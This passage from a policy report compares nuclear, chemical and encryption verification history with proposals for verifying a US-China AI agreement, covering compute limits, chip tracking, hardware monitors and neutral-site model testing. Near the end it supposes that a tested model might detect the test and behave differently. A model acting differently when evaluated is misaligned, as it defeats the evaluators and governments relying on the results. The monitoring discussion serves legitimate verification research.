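In its first report, in 1978, the group proposed that stations routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. The group then tested its ideas on real stations, mostly with natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Participation | What stations sent | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
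| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Basic measurements and parts of the recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries by the end, with 133 stations | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | Arlington only |

The group learned from the 1984 trial that it needed better equipment and common standards, and the 1991 trial convinced it that one data centre would work better than four. It might not have learned as much from years of expert discussion in Geneva.

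Progress between trials depended on politics. The Soviet delegation was cautious until July 1986, when its ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings. Ringdal and colleagues link the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Chinese experts visited NORSAR that September, and Soviet experts visited the following May.

Norway could not afford to host a data centre, but it supplied a method that the Arlington centre used. A computer has to work out which of the hundreds of signals arriving from stations around the world came from the same event. NORSAR's software divides the map into a grid. For each grid point, it calculates when a signal from that point would reach each station, then checks whether enough stations recorded a signal at the right time. The United States paid a contractor to build a global version for the third trial. It also paid for the Arlington centre, which had about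 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the negotiators took much of the seismic network and the data centre's design from the third trial. The treaty's monitoring system has 321 stations, including seismic stations and others that detect sound in the oceans and the air or collect radioactive particles and gases.

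Late in the talks, China asked for an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, and Russia refused. NORSAR's representatives suggested a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen, which could detect sound waves from the ocean when they struck the coast. Negotiators added it to the list of seismic stations, so they didn't have to reopen the agreed underwater network. Norway could solve the problem because it had a suitable island and representatives at the talks who knew what a seismometer there would record.

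The negotiators left it to member states, rather than the treaty's organisation, to decide whether a country had broken the ban. The organisation's data centre in Vienna sends them recordings and analysis, but its technical staff never have to accuse a great power. However, a country without seismologists has to rely on someone else's interpretation, and Norway keeps NORSAR partly to avoid this.

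### Inspecting a pretend warhead

Other countries can detect a nuclear test without the testing government's cooperation because the waves cross borders. Checking a warhead requires access to a guarded building, and inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons may not look inside the warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway learn how to make a bomb and forbids Norway to seek such help. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how Norwegian inspectors could confirm that Britain had dismantled a warhead without learning how it worked.

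Britain and Norway practised with an imaginary treaty between a nuclear state, "Torland", and a non-nuclear one, "Luvania". For the exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009, they swapped their real roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and British specialists playing the inspectors. This removed the risk that real weapon secrets would leak. In 2009 the inspectors spent a week following a mock warhead through dismantlement. They used seals, tags and video cameras to make sure nobody removed or swapped any part while it was out of their sight.

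According to Ringdal and colleagues, the participants concluded that inspectors should be able to track a warhead in this way with high confidence once the technology was ready. But none of their methods could prove that the object was a real warhead. A government could therefore present a decoy as a warhead, let inspectors watch every step of its destruction, and keep the real weapon.

Britain hosted the 2010 exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway carried out the inspection. The exercise focused on "managed access", the arrangements that let outsiders into a secret site while protecting what they must not see. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

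The visit was useful because it went badly. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors received no plans of the building and misunderstood its purpose because the hosts had described it ambiguously. They could not move freely enough to find routes by which someone might smuggle material out. They also could not learn how the warhead's container was built, so they could not judge whether their seals would work on it. Fire and explosives rules further reduced their time.

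The two governments concluded that treaty parties should agree on detailed procedures before inspections begin, since inspectors cannot count on the host's help. They also suggested sorting secrets by the reason for keeping them. A state must never reveal a warhead's design, but it might exchange details of a building's locks and guards with its treaty partner and then change its security to compensate.

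### A machine that answers only yes or no

Inspectors also need to measure what is inside a sealed container. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose pattern shows how much of each isotope it contains. Weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, but a government may treat the exact ratio in its warheads as secret.

Norway and Britain therefore built an "information barrier", a device that takes the full measurement, compares the ratio with an agreed threshold and displays only a pass or a fail. If the threshold is 10, samples with ratios of 12 and 25 both pass, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change it and measure again would soon narrow down the true ratio.

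The host fears that such a machine secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. To address both fears, the two countries designed it together from simple parts that anyone can buy. In 2012 they tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

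The device works in a laboratory, but the governments were still studying how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field. A pass also can't rule out a decoy, because it shows only that the container holds plutonium of the right kind.

Sweden and the United States joined Norway and Britain's work in 2015, and the four countries held another exercise at a British air force base in 2017. But the methods are meant for a treaty that no nuclear powers have yet negotiated, so nobody has used them to verify a real commitment.

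### An exam for chemical laboratories

Checks on chemical weapons are much closer to routine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, monitors compliance with a global ban that took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit factories and storage sites and investigate alleged attacks. They may send samples to designated laboratories, which have included VERIFIN at the University of Helsinki and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, the model for Gerhard Andrey's proposed AI tester. OPCW (2026) lists 29 laboratories, including Spiez, Sweden's defence research agency, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, and American and British laboratories.

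OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that, to join the list and stay on it, a laboratory needs accreditation, usually to the ISO 17025 standard, and must pass regular proficiency tests. The tests cover how it prepares and analyses samples, documents who has handled them, and reports its findings.

In a typical test, the laboratory receives several samples and has about two weeks to identify any chemicals relevant to the ban. It doesn't know in advance which ones, if any, are there. One laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the reports. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which had 15 days to analyse six samples, three of them hand sanitizer.

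To stay in good standing, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. If it falls short, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and may suspend it or remove its designation (OPCW, 2024). The same rule applies to Livermore in the United States and Spiez in Switzerland. The OPCW also shares each laboratory's ratings with its member states, so a government that doubts a finding from Spiez can check the laboratory's record.

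The tests are limited because laboratories know they are being examined and can assign their best people. The tests also measure skill rather than honesty, so a laboratory could pass every one and still lie about a real sample under pressure from its government. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by requiring at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. A false report would then have to agree with one from another laboratory, probably in another country.

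### Crypto AG and the neutral address

Switzerland was also home to one of the best-known abuses of trust in a neutral country. Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* reports that the two agencies rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages.

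Schneier's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) points out that people had long known about the weakened machines, but the documents detailing them were new. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that it exported weak devices, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Caso Crypto AG* (2020). The service began collecting the technical details it needed to break the codes itself. It did not tell the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of the inquiry. If a foreign government had asked the minister about Crypto AG, it could therefore have received an honest but misleading answer.

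The machines' Swiss origin probably made some buyers less suspicious, but it gave them no way to check what they had bought. The NORSAR array, by contrast, was in a NATO country, and the United States had openly paid for it. Gizmodo, citing the historian Olav Riste, describes an even closer arrangement, a secret 1965 agreement that let the Americans monitor seismic activity from a station in northern Norway.

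Soviet scientists came to work with NORSAR's data, even though the Soviet Union had strong reasons to distrust the station. The 1968 agreement allowed Norway to share the recordings openly, and foreign scientists could spend months at the institute. The Soviet government also knew the true size of its own tests, and stations in other countries recorded the same seismic waves, so NORSAR's rivals could have found out if it had falsified its results.

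Crypto AG was Swiss, like Spiez, but foreign governments have much better reason to trust Spiez because others set and mark its proficiency tests and analyse the same samples. A neutral country may be a more acceptable place for a laboratory, but other countries still need evidence that the laboratory's results are right.

### When the great powers wanted an answer

A lack of technical skill rarely delayed the test ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but negotiations began only in 1994, after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. Sweden and Norway could not make the negotiations start sooner. By the time they did start, however, scientists had been running a monitoring network in trials for years, and colleagues in dozens of countries trusted one another. Without those trials, the negotiators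 would have had to design a monitoring system while arguing about the rest of the treaty.

The warhead project has also had careful trials and capable scientists, but no nuclear power has yet asked for the result. Its measurements are harder to make because no signal leaves the building unless the host allows it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had still not taken effect 30 years after its adoption, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified it, including 35 of the 44, according to a conference declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other nine are the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt,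 Iran, Israel and Russia, which ratified the treaty and then withdrew its ratification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring system is running and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Sustaining domestic support for the system has been harder. Norway's parliament ratified the treaty in 1999 and told the government to act as if it were in force, but funding for monitoring at NORSAR, the country's seismic research institute, fell by about half in real terms over the next 15 years before the government restored it.

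The treaty also provides for inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and drill for radioactive samples, if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. NORSAR can estimate the location and size of a suspicious explosion recorded by the stations, but until the treaty takes effect, no country can use it to send inspectors to the site.

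## Whether small states could broker the verification of an AI agreement

To verify an agreement on AI, the United States and China would need some access to each other's chips or models, because no instrument abroad can reliably show what a data centre is computing. By contrast, Norway's NORSAR seismic array could detect a Soviet nuclear test from 4,000 kilometres away. A broker such as Singapore, Switzerland or Norway might make that access easier to accept by providing a venue, a draft text, a laboratory or inspectors. Under other proposals, the two powers would do the checking themselves or rely on hardware to do it.

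### What the parties would have to show

An agreement might limit the computing power used to train a model, ban some kinds of training, or require a model to pass tests before release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks that such an agreement would create: locating the chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and making sure that an evaluation tests the right model.

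*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. The November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility.

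Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. A training run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is 31 times the draft treaty's limit, which the run would pass in just under three days. Sixteen H100s at the same 40% utilization would need about five years to reach that limit, so the draft can leave such small groups of chips unmonitored.

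An inspector would have to establish each figure separately:

| Figure | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Count them and compare the result with sales records |
| 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | Identify the type of chip and test a few |
| 90 days | Check camera, power and network records |
| 40% of capacity | Examine records of what the chips were doing |

The last figure is the hardest to establish, but the inspector doesn't always need it. Even at full capacity, these chips could perform only 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup>, the inspector could clear the site for that period without knowing what it had computed, provided no other site had contributed to the same run. A stricter limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would require much more intrusive checks, because a single run would reach it using only 1.3% of the site's capacity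 over the 90 days. The inspector would need to know what the chips were doing almost all the time, and whether they were training a model or only answering customers' questions, which the draft allows.

Any limit would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years. The draft treaty restricts some AI research because inspectors would otherwise have to watch ever smaller groups of chips.

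### How ready the methods are

Inspectors could start counting declared chips now. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones. Undeclared older chips are a much bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as limits became stricter. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the others, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and the data centre in the example needs only 10,000.

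Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspecting data centres by video, asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. A very quick answer shows the chip is near the server. Video inspection is the only one of these methods that is already fairly well established, but the others could use existing technology or procedures.

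Visits to data centres need no new technology either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, which makes interviews practical. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that checks on people could start quickly but are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

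Hardware could report what the chips do between visits. Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on data that stays hidden from both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all traffic, and the owner could later show that the work it declared would have produced the same traffic. The design is still a schematic. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort could put devices outside the chips into use within months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread.

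*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that all these reporting methods work only on chips that the owner has declared, and only if the owner cooperates.

Model evaluation is common but rarely involves a rival government's model. The parties would need proof that they had the right model, protection for both sides' secrets, and tests that measure the danger well. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep those secrets from a well-resourced state.

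No single method is enough, so proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts more than 20 into six layers, each with a method for every part of the task. Harack and colleagues give the clearest estimate of what all this would allow:

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
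| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

There is little sign that the five years of serious effort have begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing.

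### The case for a broker

The argument for a broker has four premises:

1. The United States and China will not trust each other's measurements.
2. Both would accept a third state's measurements.
3. That state has the skill and access to make them.
4. Both want an agreement.

Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, but their draft treaty addresses this distrust without a broker. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections and appoints the head of a technical body. Each country can veto that body's decisions. Each also keeps its own satellites and intelligence agencies, and the draft explicitly supports their independent efforts to check compliance. Other states could join the treaty, but Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add only those with significant power or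 leverage over AI development.

Having rival powers inspect each other directly reflects who owns the chips and the laboratories. It also has a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions on site. A government that distrusts its rival's figures may prefer its own inspectors to those of a small state such as Norway.

In some cases the two powers may not need to inspect each other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to a May commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. The two countries could share their methods for testing dangerous capabilities through official talks or meetings of non-officials, as a July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests. Each could then run the tests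 at home. Sharing methods would help two governments that both want to avoid an accident, but it would not prove that either had kept a promise.

The better argument for a broker is that it could protect secrets. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn things that help American companies or spies, and the same is true in reverse. An inspector from a third state could check sites on behalf of both countries and report only whether each site complies.

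Harack and colleagues want the host to be a third state that is not strongly aligned with either side. Norway is a poor fit because it is in NATO. Singapore depends on American chips and signed the Pax Silica declaration. Switzerland comes closest, but the Chinese government almost certainly remembers that the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both rivals inspect and guard, where nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The rivals would need to trust the host less than the idea of a broker implies, because the host provides land, electricity and legal protection but never sees the models. The host could still seize the building, so Harack and colleagues also suggest using several sites in different countries, which would prevent any one host from extracting favours by threatening closure.

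Hardware could reduce the need for trust further. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small security processor to each AI chip to report on or restrict what it does. If the American and Chinese blocs could not agree on one design, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Both processors would check the chip's work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could rely on its own processor, and other countries could trust the pair as long as the blocs did not conspire.

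Even this system would need outside help. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to set the standard and oversee the factories, and someone other than the manufacturer to test the processors. They also suggest examining a random sample, such as one in every thousand, in great detail. If 1,000 processors had been compromised, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Laboratories in small states could do this work, much as Spiez and VERIFIN do for chemical weapons. They would need far less diplomatic standing to examine parts for the two powers than to judge the powers themselves.

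An agreement could give a small state access to AI models more easily than the skill to verify compliance. Singapore has no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models, but an agreement could require developers to provide access. Singapore's joint tests have covered language, fraud and data leaks, and its institute has published little on the most dangerous capabilities. Norway has practised inspecting warheads but not data centres. Both countries could learn the necessary skills, but they would need years and some help from the developers.

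The weakest premise is that the United States and China want an agreement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Xinhua described them as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither government announced any limit that would need checking, and the reports mention no broker.

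On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule, but it concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

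The two governments also have different amounts to lose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

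On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's company newsletter *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. If a serious accident persuaded the US government to seek an agreement, negotiators would quickly need verification methods that work. Small states can help prepare those methods, but they cannot make the US or China want a limit.

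### Testing two models at a neutral site

Suppose the two governments agree to block the release of any model that succeeds in more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. An American company and a Chinese company each send a new model to a neutral site for testing.

The parties need to agree on what counts as a success, how long a model may try, which tools it gets and which languages it works in. They also need a rule for close results. If the limit is 20% and a model succeeds in 18 of 100 attacks, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 27%, so the test doesn't show that the model is under the limit. The parties could require more attacks, or insist that the whole range fall below 20%.

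Each side would want to write some of the attacks in secret, so that the other could not train its model on them. With confidential computing, both sides could review the code that runs the tests while the attacks and the models stayed hidden.

Singapore could supply a first draft now. Its institute has learned from joint tests how small differences in settings change a score, and American and Chinese companies contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But Singapore has no one to negotiate with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government has a body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. Scientists from the two countries might approve Singapore's draft and then find no official with the authority to sign it.

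A stolen copy of a frontier model would save a competitor an enormous amount of work, so each company would bring its model to the site encrypted. Either government might also insist on the right to wipe the site's computers at any time.

The site must also prove that it tested the model the company later sells. Software can calculate a short code from the model's file, and changing the file would change the code. If the model in the company's data centres produces the same code, it is the one that passed. An updated model would need a new test.

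The choice of chips could cause a dispute, because neither side can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. The site could borrow the idea of paired processors and run every test twice, once on American chips and once on Chinese ones. Individual answers might differ slightly, but a large gap between the scores would need an explanation.

Switzerland could draw on the staff of its Alps supercomputer and on long experience of protecting foreign delegations, but it has no suitable building. Harack and colleagues think that construction could begin at once, though they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. Converting an existing data centre might save little, since both sides would want to inspect all of it. Singapore has plenty of data centres, but companies there now need American licences for advanced chips, so Washington could delay the site's opening.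 Norway learned from exercises with Britain how to let visitors into a secret building, which would help with the site's rules but not with its computers.

Software could run most of the tests, but people would have to investigate odd results. In one arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe, a human assessor sees only the material that the model's owner has agreed to show, and reports a single yes or no for each judgement. Because the assessor's memory can't be erased, they might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for several years afterwards.

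Norway could supply people who have worked under similar restrictions, and Singapore could supply testers. The parties would have to check for conflicts of interest. A Singaporean assessor would be a poor choice if the American model were Claude, because the Singaporean state has a stake in Anthropic. The larger problem is a shortage of independent experts, because many of the people who can test frontier models for hacking skills work for the developers or for firms that the developers pay.

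The parties could test candidate teams the way the OPCW tests chemical laboratories, by giving each team a model with known faults and seeing which faults it finds. Switzerland's Apertus would make a good practice model because its training data is open.

An exact test score could reveal how far a company has got, so the site might report only a pass or a fail, the number of attacks it ran and the model's identifying code. Norway and Britain's plutonium detector similarly limits what it reports. Singapore has experience publishing the results of joint tests without revealing which model got which score.

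Nobody has settled what assessors should do if they discover a danger that the agreement doesn't cover. During testing, a model might find an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and assessors sworn to secrecy could not warn anyone. The agreement should let them report the flaw to the software's maker without naming the model.

**Settling disputes.** If the American model fails, its developer may blame the test, and may be right, since the safety institutes' joint tests contained errors. The site should therefore keep complete records and hold some attacks in reserve, and a laboratory in another country should be able to repeat the test. If the model passes, the Chinese government may suspect that the model detected the test and behaved differently. More realistic tests would reduce that doubt but not remove it.

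Governments, not the staff, should decide whether a country has broken the agreement, as under the test-ban treaty. Switzerland could host the discussion and provide a diplomat to chair it, but it could not force either side to accept an answer. The draft treaty has the same weakness because its Executive Council acts by consensus, so a serious dispute between its two founding members could end in deadlock.

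The governments would still need to inspect chips and data centres, since the site would clear only the two models it received.

### Venue, drafter, laboratory and inspector

These jobs require different amounts of trust, and one state need not do them all.

| Role | What the state would do | Best candidate of the three | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Provide the site and legal protection | Switzerland | No secure site that both powers have inspected |
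| Drafter | Write definitions and test procedures | Singapore | No clear official counterpart in either government |
| Laboratory | Run tests and examine verification devices | None yet for frontier models | Too few experts, and no exam to prove their skill |
| Inspector | Visit data centres and count chips | Norway, for its practice | NATO membership and no data-centre experience |

Drafting an agreement requires the least trust, because both powers can read every word and refuse to sign. Hosting a venue requires somewhat more, though joint guards and inspections limit what the host could do. A laboratory has to show that its results are right. An inspector has to enter a powerful country's sites and may have to report a problem, at the risk of retaliation. Small states are best suited to roles in which the rivals can check their work, and least suited to inspecting alone. A multinational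 team under an international body would protect its members better, because no single government would have to answer for the team's findings. The institution that Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore could employ such a team, if the great powers joined it.

Separating the roles would also reduce conflicts of interest. A host that earned money and prestige from the site would have a motive to please both parties, so it should not score the tests. The state that wrote the tests would be slow to admit faults in them, so another laboratory should handle complaints.

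The three states could test much of this without waiting for the United States and China. Singapore has a strong reason to start because it needs to convince the US government that chips in its data centres stay there. It could invite Norwegian inspectors to count the chips at one site, use response times to check the chips' location, and ask a Swiss laboratory to review the evidence. The three states would need the data centre owner's consent and perhaps the chipmaker's help. The inspectors would probably encounter locked rooms, missing records and arguments about trade secrets, as the Norwegians did at the British weapons site in 2010. They could then revise the procedures before a treaty depended on them.
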